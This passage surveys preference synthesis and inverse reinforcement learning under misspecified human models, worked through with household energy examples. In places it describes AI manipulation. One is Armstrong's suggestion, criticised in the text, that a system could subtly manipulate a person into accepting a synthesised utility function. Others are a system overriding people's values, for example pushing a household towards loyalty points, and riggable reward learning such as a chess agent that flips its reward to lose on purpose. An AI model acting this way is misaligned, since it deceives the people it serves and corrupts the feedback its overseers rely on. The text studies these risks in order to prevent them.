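Armstrong then lowers the weights of preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, because people have no experience of these situations and their concepts may not apply there. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the ordinary sense. He acknowledges that this penalty comes from the designer, not the person, who may feel completely certain about heaven.

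The method then groups similar preferences and extends each group into a preference that can compare any two possible worlds by one criterion. For instance, a fear of mugging could become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. Some concepts split into several when extended. A liking for "natural" products may make little sense in a world with very different technology, but the word usually suggests "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and those ideas apply to a wider range of worlds.

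*Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example from October 2019, shows how many choices this step involves. A robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins comes across a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, treat it as a red cube that earns a smaller reward, or use two spare bins for things in between. A purple icosahedron, which has twenty faces, is even harder to classify. Its colour doesn't help, so this robot uses its next strongest association, sharp edges, and treats the object as closer to a cube, though a robot with other associations might have classified it as an egg.

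People's most important concepts raise the same difficulty. One commenter had partial preferences for positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to generalise them, because nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should be able to generalise preferences. He replied that this was instead a symbol grounding problem, and agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it.

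That reply shifts the problem without reducing it. In everyday life, consciousness occurs together with a living body, cries of pain and many other signs, and the hard cases are those where some of these signs are present and others are missing. In those cases, a system that followed its strongest association would decide which beings matter the same way the robot decided about the icosahedron.

### From weights to utilities

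Armstrong first planned to combine the preferences by multiplying each by its weight and adding them up. He expected contradictions to do little harm because compromises are usually available. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play violent online games.

*Toy model piece 5* shows that plain addition can fail even when the preferences don't conflict. Suppose a household compares heating systems and makes five judgments, each with a weight of 1. It prefers a heat pump to a gas boiler and an oil boiler, and it prefers a gas boiler to an oil boiler, electric heaters and a wood stove. Under addition, the preferred system in each judgment gains half a point and the other loses half a point.

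| System | Addition | Energy minimising |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gas boiler | 1 | 0 |
| Oil boiler | −1 | −0.67 |
| Electric heaters | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wood stove | −0.5 | −1 |

The gas boiler ties with the heat pump, although the household prefers the heat pump in the only direct comparison between them. If the household also preferred the gas boiler to an open fire, the gas boiler would come first. The judgment between the heat pump and the oil boiler follows from two of the others, yet adding it increases the gap between those two systems from 1 to 2.

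The replacement treats each preference as trying to set the distance between two outcomes. If preference $i$ ranks $H_i$ above $G_i$ with weight $w_i$, the combined utility function $U$ is the one that minimises an "energy":

$$\sum_i w_i\Big(w_i - \big[U(H_i) - U(G_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

This form applies when each preference compares two outcomes. The weight appears twice because it represents both how large the gap should be and how much it matters to get the gap right. The last column of the table shows the solution, with the gas boiler set to zero. The heat pump is now ahead, and its distance from the oil boiler is 4/3.

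When two preferences conflict, this rule gives the same result as addition. If a preference for lower emissions favours a wind contract over a coal contract with a weight of 3, and a preference for a lower price favours coal with a weight of 2, wind is ahead by 1. When two preferences agree, the combined gap can be smaller than the stronger preference would produce alone. With weights of 3 and 2 in favour of wind, the gap is $(3^2 + 2^2)/(3+2) = 2.6$. That makes sense if both weights are measurements of one preference, such as answers to two wordings of a question. But if they are separate reasons for choosing wind, the second shouldn't weaken the first, so the rule requires someone to group the preferences correctly beforehand.

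Another problem arises when no chain of comparisons connects some groups of outcomes. The comparisons then don't determine how far apart the groups should be, so *Toy model piece 5* gives every group the same average utility. In the robot example, this produced positive values for some positions of a blue egg on the conveyor belt, although the robot's only view about eggs on the belt was that it was bad for them to move along it.

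### A worked example with meta-preferences

Suppose the solar-panel household must choose a wind, gas or coal contract. Thinking about emissions, it judges wind better than gas and gas better than coal, each with a weight of 2. Thinking about price, it judges coal better than wind, with a weight of 4. These judgments form a loop, so no ranking satisfies all of them.

Let $x$ be the utility of wind minus that of gas, and $y$ the utility of gas minus that of coal. The energy is then

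$$2(2-x)^2 + 2(2-y)^2 + 4(4+x+y)^2$$

which is smallest at $x = y = -1.2$. The price judgment wins, and coal comes first.

The household also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 3, for being less influenced by money. As in the robot example, this lowers the weight of the price judgment from 4 to 1, so wind ranks first.

Meta-preferences can also be about the procedure itself. The robot example includes one for trusting uncertain answers less, which reduces each weight by its standard deviation across different wordings of the question. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for the two judgments about emissions and 1.5 for the one about price.

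| Version | Weights (wind over gas, gas over coal, coal over wind) | Wind | Gas | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preferences | 2, 2, 4 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Money should matter less | 2, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Uncertain answers count less | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | −0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the two reductions add up to more than 4. Weights can't be negative, so the price judgment's weight becomes zero. The household wanted money to matter less, but in the resulting utility function money doesn't affect this choice at all. Similarly, the robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter is stronger than each of the preferences about the conveyor belt, so it removes them completely.

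The subtraction also assumes that the two kinds of weight are on the same scale. If the household's meta-preference had a weight of 1, coal would still score highest, and at 2 the three contracts would tie. The choice of contract therefore depends on how much the household wants a lower bill compared with how much it wishes it cared less about bills, and it isn't obvious how to measure one against the other.

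Armstrong doesn't let higher-level preferences automatically override lower-level ones. A vague wish to follow some formal standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. He also lets the meta-preferences about the procedure determine the role of reasoning, as *Toy model #6* explains, so rational argument is one of several ways to settle contradictions. People who can't find the flaw in an argument don't always change their minds, and that may be good if their reasoning skills are limited.

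Armstrong treats preferences about identity separately. Wanting to understand black holes oneself differs from wanting somebody to understand them, and wanting to do one's share for the climate differs from wanting emissions to fall. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so he suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, a function that stays close to the lowest score. If a person wants to be honest and generous, great honesty then can't make up for almost no generosity, because scores of 9 and 1 have the same sum as 5 and 5 but a minimum of 1 instead of 5.

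In the robot's version, the robot doesn't care beforehand whether it or a colleague does the sorting, but halfway through it wants to have contributed at least as much as the colleague. The procedure has to specify which attitude counts. If the robot would rather go by its future preferences but has predicted them wrongly, the procedure can use the correct prediction.

### Choices and stated reasons as proxies

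Nobody can read partial preferences from a brain in this detail, so an observer still has to rely mostly on what people choose and say. The agenda treats both as evidence of partial preferences, which also explains why each one fails.

A stated preference is a good proxy when the person has reason to be truthful about what they are thinking. It is a poor one when, for example, a household tells a green-minded neighbour that it bought solar panels for the climate but really had another reason. A choice reflects only the mental model the person was using at the time, so if the household chose a coal contract while thinking about its bill, that choice is poor evidence of what it thinks about emissions. Long reflection, which some researchers would use as the standard, can fail because a person's values may drift during it.

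Armstrong argues that without such explanations, designers correct each method by adding exceptions until they can't think of any more problems, which leaves the problems they couldn't foresee. An AI system given the reason for each exception could add new ones itself. For example, if it were told that the remark to the neighbour was unreliable because the household wanted to make a good impression, it could discount a similar remark on a form that the neighbours will read.

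The explanations show why a source fails, but not how likely it is to have failed in a given case. An observer who wants to combine a choice with a remark still needs to estimate how reliable each one is, for example by using a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback, as Jeon and colleagues do.

### Objections to the design

A critic who liked the agenda better than most proposals still thought it had too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years building in features that made sense to people, and then larger models with more computing power did better without them. In the critic's view, designing the synthesis now is like designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. The critic also distrusted the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out.

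*Ultra-simplified research agenda*, a condensed version of the proposal, argues that programmers will have to build a theory of mind into AI systems deliberately, because people use theirs without being able to spell it out. This drew a similar objection from a reader, who pointed out that people can't spell out how they recognise pictures of cats either, yet general learning methods do this better than hand-made rules. The reply was that such methods might learn a theory of mind from the right data, but that this wouldn't settle preferences that are underdefined to begin with.

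Both sides have a point. Ying and colleagues have since had language models write small models of what a person sees, wants and does, so at least some of the hand-made parts look replaceable. But a better learning method can't find the correct weight for the household's meta-preference if there isn't one. The first critic went further, saying that a person's utility function exists only in the AI system's model of that person, so there are no "actual preferences" to check it against. Armstrong agreed, and gave this as one reason he speaks of synthesis.

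Other readers doubted that the output should be a utility function. One gave the example of a robot that should accept correction from people. This is a requirement on how the robot makes decisions, and restating it as a score for states of the world takes several awkward steps, each of which can introduce errors. Armstrong defends utility functions on practical grounds. He expects people's preferences to become fixed before long, as people gain the power to modify themselves, and utility functions are more stable under such changes than other kinds of goal. He would rather start with a stable function that is good enough than let unstable preferences keep changing until they happen to become stable. His function can also score histories and the person's own conduct, so it can include preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead.

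Some preferences refer to themselves. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. A wish for a simple moral system could instead keep reinforcing itself. Armstrong avoids most of these loops by arranging meta-preferences in levels, each of which can alter only the levels below, and by starting from a fixed procedure that the meta-preferences can then modify. He lists the cases that don't fit into levels as unsolved.

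A person may also reject the result. Armstrong expects most people to answer "no!" if an AI system tells them "this is what you really prefer", partly because they dislike being told. Involving the person in the construction might help. He also suggests that, if the function seems safe, the system might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter asked why the system shouldn't let people change the function instead, and warned that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. The commenter's option seems better, because the questions are kept short to stop the AI system from shaping the preferences it is supposed to learn, and manipulating the person afterwards would undo that protection.

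A faithful synthesis removes preferences that rest on factual errors, such as a belief that trees can think, but it keeps bad values, so a selfish or bigoted person's utility function will be selfish or bigoted. Armstrong treats combining different people's functions as a separate problem, and suggests removing the wish to harm others at that stage. One commenter objected that the procedure relies on each person's own meta-preferences. The commenter argued that many people seem to have terrible ones, and that because meta-preferences differ between people, they can't all lead to the moral truth, if there is one. The commenter also feared that the procedure would lock in people's values before anyone had a reliable way to settle philosophical questions. Armstrong replied that he would give the ordinary preferences of people with terrible meta-preferences more weight than their meta-preferences,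 and that he finds it very unlikely that anyone will produce compelling reasons to follow one particular moral theory.

He responds to the general worry about bad outcomes by saying that the procedure includes all of a person's preferences. If some combination of views on pain and autonomy seemed to imply that everyone should be killed, a strong preference against killing everyone would counteract this. He adds that a clever AI system would recognise any failure that people can recognise, such as ending all human contact because it is sometimes painful. When a commenter asked how anyone could make the system aim at the ideal synthesis, he said more research was needed.

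### Values without an exchange rate

All these steps assume that any two of a person's values can be put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one against another.

Suppose a developer wants to build a wind farm on the hill opposite the household. The household cares about emissions and about the view, and after much thought it judges neither outcome better. The developer then offers to take €50 a year off its bill. If the two outcomes had been exactly equal, the €50 would make the wind farm the better one. Most people in this position would probably still be torn. No utility function can represent that, because it would have to give the two original outcomes the same number, and any improvement to one would then put it ahead.

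Armstrong's weights don't distinguish being torn between two outcomes from not caring which one happens. In *Toy model piece 5*, a low weight means both that one outcome is hardly better than the other and that the person doesn't much care about their order. Both are true of somebody choosing between two similar pens. The household on the hill also finds neither outcome better, but it cares a great deal which one it gets.

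A standard argument for forcing a comparison anyway is that the household could otherwise lose money through a series of swaps. If it finds the wind farm with the discount and the untouched view incomparable, it may be willing to swap the discounted wind farm for the view. It may then swap the view for the wind farm without the discount, which leaves it €50 a year worse off than when it started. A utility function rules out such sequences. So would a rule against accepting anything worse than an option one has already given up, although following that rule requires remembering past choices.

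In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong accepts that some exchange rates don't exist. For most people, he says, the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined. He thinks that this does little harm, because hardly any of the possible answers lead to a world without art or a world without people. Diminishing returns are the reason. If an AI system divides resources between two values, giving a share $s$ to the first and the rest to the second, it could maximise

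$$w\ln(s) + (1-w)\ln(1-s)$$

The best share for the first value is then $s = w$. If nobody can say whether $w$ should be 0.3 or 0.7, the first value gets between 30% and 70% of the resources, and neither value is abandoned. A plain weighted sum of the two shares would give all the resources to whichever value had the larger weight.

This is a good reply where compromise is possible, and Armstrong expects the future to be rich enough to allow plenty of compromises. It is less helpful to the household on the hill if the developer can only build the whole wind farm or nothing. It also fails when two values are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of two readings of a person's wishes. In one, they want their bank balance always to be high. In the other, they want it to be high until a certain date and low afterwards. No mixture satisfies both after that date. Armstrong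 would ignore the second reading unless the person's behaviour or preferences gave some evidence for it.

Observers could also try to measure when people can't compare their options. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Indecision Modeling*, turned theories from philosophy, psychology and economics into mathematical models of indecision. They tested the models on an online survey in which people decided which patients should receive donated organs. The models cover both people who are allowed to say they are undecided and people who have to choose. The distinction matters for Armstrong's questions because a question that allows only two answers records a preference even when the person has none.

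### Tests and later work

The robot example is a calculation on paper about an agent that its inventor made up after failing to find a suitable one in the machine learning literature. It assumes that machine learning has already grouped the answers and recognised the unimportant differences between them, and that the robot's symbols have known meanings. In January 2020, Armstrong tried a synthesis on himself by ranking the Star Wars films. He had no existing order in his head, so he built one from comparisons. One film he expected to rank higher kept losing one-on-one comparisons, and he marked some films as equal mainly because he couldn't compare them. A reader asked whether the ranking had anything to do with decisions or only made his ratings consistent, a question that could be asked about any synthesised utility function.

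By 2022, Armstrong was working at a company, Aligned AI, on what he calls concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its usual signs no longer occur together. This corresponds to the generalising step of the agenda. He told AXRP that the company had published a benchmark of photographs in which every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the image and every unsmiling person has "sad". Training on these photographs leaves it ambiguous whether an AI system's label refers to the face or the word. When the system is later given images of smiling people with "sad" written across them, it should detect the mismatch and produce both interpretations as candidates.

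Armstrong concluded from an even simpler task that unlabelled images can show which features matter. Each labelled image in the task shows two handwritten zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower, but each curve of each digit would also distinguish the images. If some unlabelled images have a zero above a one, the system should separate the upper digit from the lower. If some have mismatched left and right halves, it should separate those instead. He reported that standard training methods were enough for this.

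These tests concern what a label means and don't involve weights or meta-preferences. In the interview, Armstrong still didn't know whether it was better to extend a person's ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or to start with the meta-preferences. He thought this was a question for experiment. He offered equality before the law as a historical precedent for the synthesis as a whole. People's feelings about fairness vary with how a situation is described, but societies drew from them a fairly simple principle that many people now accept, and left out many of those feelings in the process.

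## Protecting the inference against a wrong model of the person

Armstrong's synthesis and the methods before it all depend on a model of how a person's values lead to what they think, say and do. No such model is exactly right. An observer who trusts a wrong model can become almost certain of something false, and a system that acts on its conclusions may even gain by changing the person to fit them.

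### Confidence in a false conclusion

In a post on inverse reinforcement learning for the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work takes the same effort on any day, and finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. The woman cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day.

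Bayesian inference on her choices gave different results under two models. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she wrote it on the ninth day, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as random error. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

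More data can make this kind of error worse. Suppose the solar-panel household wants panels but keeps putting off the order. An observer who assumes noisy rationality gives a household that wants panels a 27% chance of waiting in any month, and one that doesn't want them a 73% chance. Each month of waiting then multiplies the observer's odds that the household doesn't want panels by 2.7. If the odds start even, they reach about 400 to 1 after six months and 160,000 to 1 after a year.

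Testing a model's predictions may not reveal that it is wrong about the person. Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time, and one who understands the goal could do worse by getting a few details wrong. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which in this example would be the prediction for day 100.

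Forgetfulness can mislead an observer too. In another of their examples, somebody keeps forgetting a password and so appears to want to reset it.

### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors an observer can afford. They write $g$ for the way the person's true reward function $R^*$ produces behaviour, and $f$ for the way the observer assumes it does. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function $R_h$ that would explain the behaviour if the assumption were true:

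$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

They then ask whether $R_h$ has the same best policies as $R^*$ or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order. The table includes maximal causal entropy, which is related to noisy rationality and assumes that the person gives up some reward to act less predictably.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
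|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

Assuming noisy rationality is therefore fairly safe for someone who gets most decisions right, but not for the procrastinator, because she does the worse thing on most days.

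The result about $\beta$ is compatible with the finding by Ghosal and colleagues that a wrong $\beta$ made inference substantially worse, because they gave the observer limited data. With unlimited data from one source, a wrong $\beta$ stretches or shrinks all the inferred values by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. When an observer combines choices with statements, $\beta$ also sets how much each source counts, and an error there can change the ranking.

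None of the three models is robust to an error in the person's discount factor. Suppose the observer assumes that the household's discount factor is 0.90 a year, and that the household's reward function might include an additional bonus of 900 for installing panels and a penalty of 100 in every later year. At 0.90, the penalties total 900 when discounted to installation, so the addition wouldn't change what the household does and the observer can't tell whether it is there. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the penalties total 1,011, and the addition makes panels worse by 111. A system that planned with the right discount factor and the reward function with the addition might advise against panels that the household wants.

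Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They prove that any error about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions, however small, can lead to an inferred reward function that is 0.5 away from the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that these results should apply to most behavioural models.

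Even if the observer's model predicts behaviour almost perfectly, the inferred ranking can provably be nearly the reverse of the true one. For example, suppose one household values wind 0.001 more than coal, and another values coal 0.001 more than wind. At $\beta = 1$, they would choose wind 50.025% and 49.975% of the time respectively, so an observer whose model is off by a twentieth of a percentage point could mistake one household for the other. The mistake would barely matter to either household, since neither has a strong preference. It would matter more if a system applied the inferred ranking to decisions with far higher stakes.

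These are worst cases, and some are odd. Few people would believe that a household gets a thrill worth 900 from installing panels and then suffers every year. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer could avoid some of the results by excluding such reward functions, as long as the true one isn't excluded too. They note in an earlier paper that if a list of reward functions has a 95% chance of including the true one, and the assumed model is robust for every function on the list, an observer who chooses from it will be right at least 95% of the time.

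### How the error grows

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also show that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. More hopefully, they prove that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error if a single reward function fits the data best and the likelihood is strongly log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards at some minimum rate in every direction.

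The curvature matters because the observer picks the reward function at the peak of the log-likelihood. If a model error changes the slope of the log-likelihood by 0.1 and the curvature is 2, the peak moves by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05. With a curvature of 0.02, it could move by 5. The likelihood is nearly flat for the household that waits month after month, because many combinations of wants and impatience explain the waiting about equally well.

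Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They also criticise the measure of error, which directly compares the numbers in two reward functions. It counts doubling every number as an error, although that doesn't change what a person wants, and it counts two nearly flat reward functions as close even when their rankings are opposite.

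Recent extensions mostly add conditions under which errors stay small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward function near the true one explains the person's behaviour. The person's losses then grow with the square of the gap between the two functions, and the learned reward function works about as well in a new environment as the person would. This helps a system that learns from a skilled driver, but not one that learns from the procrastinator, who behaves like somebody with very different wants. A system that only does as well as the household also can't correct the household's mistakes.

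*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with a learner that has to estimate parts of the world it can't see. Errors in those estimates add a term to the reward error, separate from the error caused by having few comparisons. Collecting more comparisons would shrink only the second error.

An observer may get no warning that the model is wrong. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits the maximum-entropy model under some reward function. The method will therefore return a definite reward function for the procrastinator too, but it may not be hers.

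### What a second source can and cannot repair

A second source of evidence is most useful if it doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption. Every choice the household makes over time depends on how it discounts the future, so observing more choices won't show whether its reward function contains the bonus of 900 and the yearly penalties. If the household says it has never regretted owning panels, that is evidence against the penalties however much it discounts the future. The observer still has to assume that people notice and report such regrets.

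Watching the person in other environments can also help somewhat. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently different ways, the inferred reward function carries over to new environments even when the observer can't identify it completely. The result still requires a correct model of how the person decides.

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they are less likely to fail together. Suppose a household's choices and its stated reasons each correctly indicate whether its motive is money or climate 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they always fail together, perhaps because the household both buys and speaks to impress the neighbours, they always agree but are right only 80% of the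 time.

If their errors are independent, these two sources should disagree 32% of the time, so an observer who almost never finds a conflict should suspect a shared error. The sources could also be more accurate than the observer thought. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs evidence that isn't affected by the suspected cause of the shared error, such as a contract that the household chose when no neighbour could find out.

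### Keeping several models and acting cautiously

Steinhardt and Evans's more flexible model did better because it allowed more than one explanation for waiting. The observer of the solar-panel household could likewise start with a 50% probability that the household doesn't want panels, 25% that it wants them and is noisily rational, and 25% that it wants them but procrastinates. If procrastinators wait as often as households that don't want panels, 73% of the time, the probability that the household wants panels falls from 50% to 33% over six months and then stays there. The observer is right to remain unsure, because waiting can't distinguish a household that procrastinates from one that doesn't want panels.

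Considering several models of the person protects the inference only if at least one of them is close to the truth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's errors assumes that their policy doesn't change. A household choosing its first electricity contract may still be finding out what it likes, so its early mistakes should count less than its later choices.

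If several reward functions remain, a system can look for an action that does reasonably well under all of them. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats this as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward function that makes it look worst. Here is a small example with three contracts:

| Contract | If money matters | If the climate matters | Worst case |
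|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap coal | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-priced wind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expensive wind | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The mid-priced contract has the best worst case. But if the system also considered a household that wants more emissions, with values of 0, −2 and −3, cheap coal would have the best worst case instead. One absurd candidate can decide the outcome, and many such candidates remain under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The method therefore becomes useful only after normative assumptions have ruled some of them out.

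*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a related approach to AI agents. It considers every account of how an agent sees the world that fits the agent's past behaviour, and works out which actions the agent might take under any of them. An observer could similarly ask which conclusions about the household hold under every remaining model.

When the models disagree about something that matters, the system can ask the household. After three months of waiting, the noisy-rationality model already gives odds of 20 to 1 that the household doesn't want panels, while the mixed model gives 2 to 1. A system relying on the first model alone would have little reason to ask, so disagreement between models is a better trigger for the question than one model's uncertainty. Because people readily defend choices they never made, the question should be open, such as "What are your plans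 for the roof?"

### Changing the person to suit the system

A system that acts as well as observes can change the evidence it learns from. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the product, concludes that they really like it.

In their model, the system has a single decision. It can leave alone a person who perfectly pursues a reward function $R$, or it can override the person, who will then perfectly pursue another reward function, $R^a$, of the system's choosing. Three explanations fit the person's behaviour in both cases:

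| Planner | Reward function | Meaning of the override |
|---|---|---|
| Always rational | $R$ if left alone, $R^a$ if overridden | The person now wants something else and pursues it well |
| Rational only if left alone | $R$ if left alone, $R^a$ if overridden | The person has lost their rationality but by coincidence still does what they now want |
| Rational only if left alone | $R$ in both cases | The person still wants the same things but the system makes them act otherwise |

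If the override were coercive brain surgery, most people would choose the explanation in the last row. A sensible system might give the other two a combined probability $\epsilon$ of only 1%. Leaving the person alone is worth $V_R^*$, the most that anybody can achieve by $R$. Overriding them is worth

$$\epsilon V_{R^a}^* + (1-\epsilon)V_R^{\pi^a}$$

where $\pi^a$ is the policy the overridden person follows. Because the system chooses $R^a$, it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and doesn't interfere much with $R$.

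Suppose the household wants low bills and low emissions, and can achieve 10 by that standard. An electricity supplier's system could make the household care about loyalty points instead, which the supplier can hand out freely and which would be worth 100 by the new standard. A household chasing points would still achieve 9.5 by its old standard. Even if the system assigns a 99% probability to the household not really wanting the points, the expected value of the override is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is higher than the 10 achieved without it.

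The incentive is stronger if the person makes mistakes. If the household achieves only 8 by its own standard, the system could raise this to 10 by making the household pursue its original values perfectly, even without a doubtful reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that a helpful robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose detecting overrides by regret. An action overrides the person if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour falls far short of what is best according to $R$. This test catches a household that the system has pushed into ruinous contracts. But a household loses only 0.5 by chasing loyalty points, so the test would hardly detect that the system had replaced what the household cares about. The test also counts it as an override when the system fails to make an irrational person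 rational. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Applying the test also requires already knowing $R$.

Process evidence offers limited protection here, because if the advertising works, the household will look longer at the points, choose them faster and sincerely say that it wants them. A record of the household's reasons from before the campaign would be more useful.

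### Learning that the system cannot rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it, and set out conditions that would remove the incentive to steer what the system learns. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer it gets. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, and is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor.

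| What the child expects | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | It can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the answer | Riggable |

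In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the system's actions merely help it find them out. If $h$ is the history of what the system has done and seen, and $\mu$ is a possible environment, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

An unriggable process satisfies a weaker condition. The reward function the system learns, averaged over all possible outcomes, must be the same whatever policy the system follows.

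A riggable process can make a system act against every goal it is considering. The child would give up 1 point, whichever career it ended up with, for the chance to ask its mother, because 9 points is still more than 1. But it would have been better off keeping the point, whether it ought to become a banker or a doctor.

Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues describe a system that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each reward function has a 50% chance whether or not the system does this, so the process is unriggable, but the system will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They prove that unriggable learning rules out this kind of manipulation,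 in expectation, if the set of possible environments is large enough, and they present a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

The solar-panel household could face the same problem as the child if one partner cares about price and the other about emissions. A system that finds low bills easier to deliver would score highest by asking the partner who cares about price. It could get the same effect by how it words the question. Developers could prevent both by fixing whom the system will ask, and in what words, before the answer can affect its score.

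### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can also reduce misspecification by changing how people answer instead of changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by asking people to compare short stretches of driving in a simple delivery game. The game deducted 1 point for each move and awarded 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

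When people compare two stretches of driving, developers commonly assume that they prefer the one that earns more points. An alternative assumption is that they prefer the one with less regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best possible driving. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin earns one. One car makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while another makes three moves towards the destination. The first car has the higher score (−2 against −3), but it now needs six more moves than the second to finish, so it will end up 5 points behind if both take the shortest route from there.

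Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards one or the other of these standards. They showed some people the relevant figures for each stretch and trained others to work them out. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". The table shows whether people's answers moved significantly towards the intended standard, and whether the reward functions learned from those answers improved.

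| Intervention | People per group | Points earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39–43 | Answers moved, rewards improved | Answers moved, rewards improved |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Answers moved, rewards got worse | Answers moved, rewards improved |
| Training in a different game | 10 | Answers moved, rewards improved | No shift, but rewards improved |
| Changing the question | 9 | Answers moved, rewards improved | No significant shift, but rewards improved |

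People can evidently learn to answer in the way a model assumes, but conforming more closely didn't always produce better reward functions. The researchers attribute the failure in the second row to the standard, because the points earned in short stretches can leave the reward function ambiguous. Some reward functions also improved without a significant shift in the answers. With about ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

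Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping they would judge each path by its results, including where the car ended up. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret.

The interventions were meant to change only how people expressed their reward functions, not the reward functions themselves. That was easy to arrange in this game because the researchers had taught everyone the point values beforehand. A clearer question removes an ambiguity, because "Which path do you prefer?" could be about luck or skill, and an observer who doesn't know which one people have in mind will misread some of their answers.

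When the household is choosing solar panels, nobody can supply the right values in advance. Instructing it to judge each quote over the panels' whole lifetime sets the period to consider and leaves the household free to care about money, emissions or the look of the roof. Training it to calculate lifetime savings would make its answers more consistent and easier to model, but would remove emissions from the judgment, so the observer would recover the standard the trainer had taught. Even the instruction about lifetimes isn't entirely neutral if the household has good reasons to favour the near future, such as a plan to move.

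Training people to follow a model also makes errors in the model harder to detect. Normally, a poor fit between a model and people's answers suggests that the model is wrong. After training, a good fit mainly shows that people learned what they were taught. Developers could keep an untrained group, learn a reward function from each group, and have both groups judge the results of acting on each one. If untrained people consistently rejected the results of the trained group's reward function, the training had probably changed more than the way people expressed themselves.

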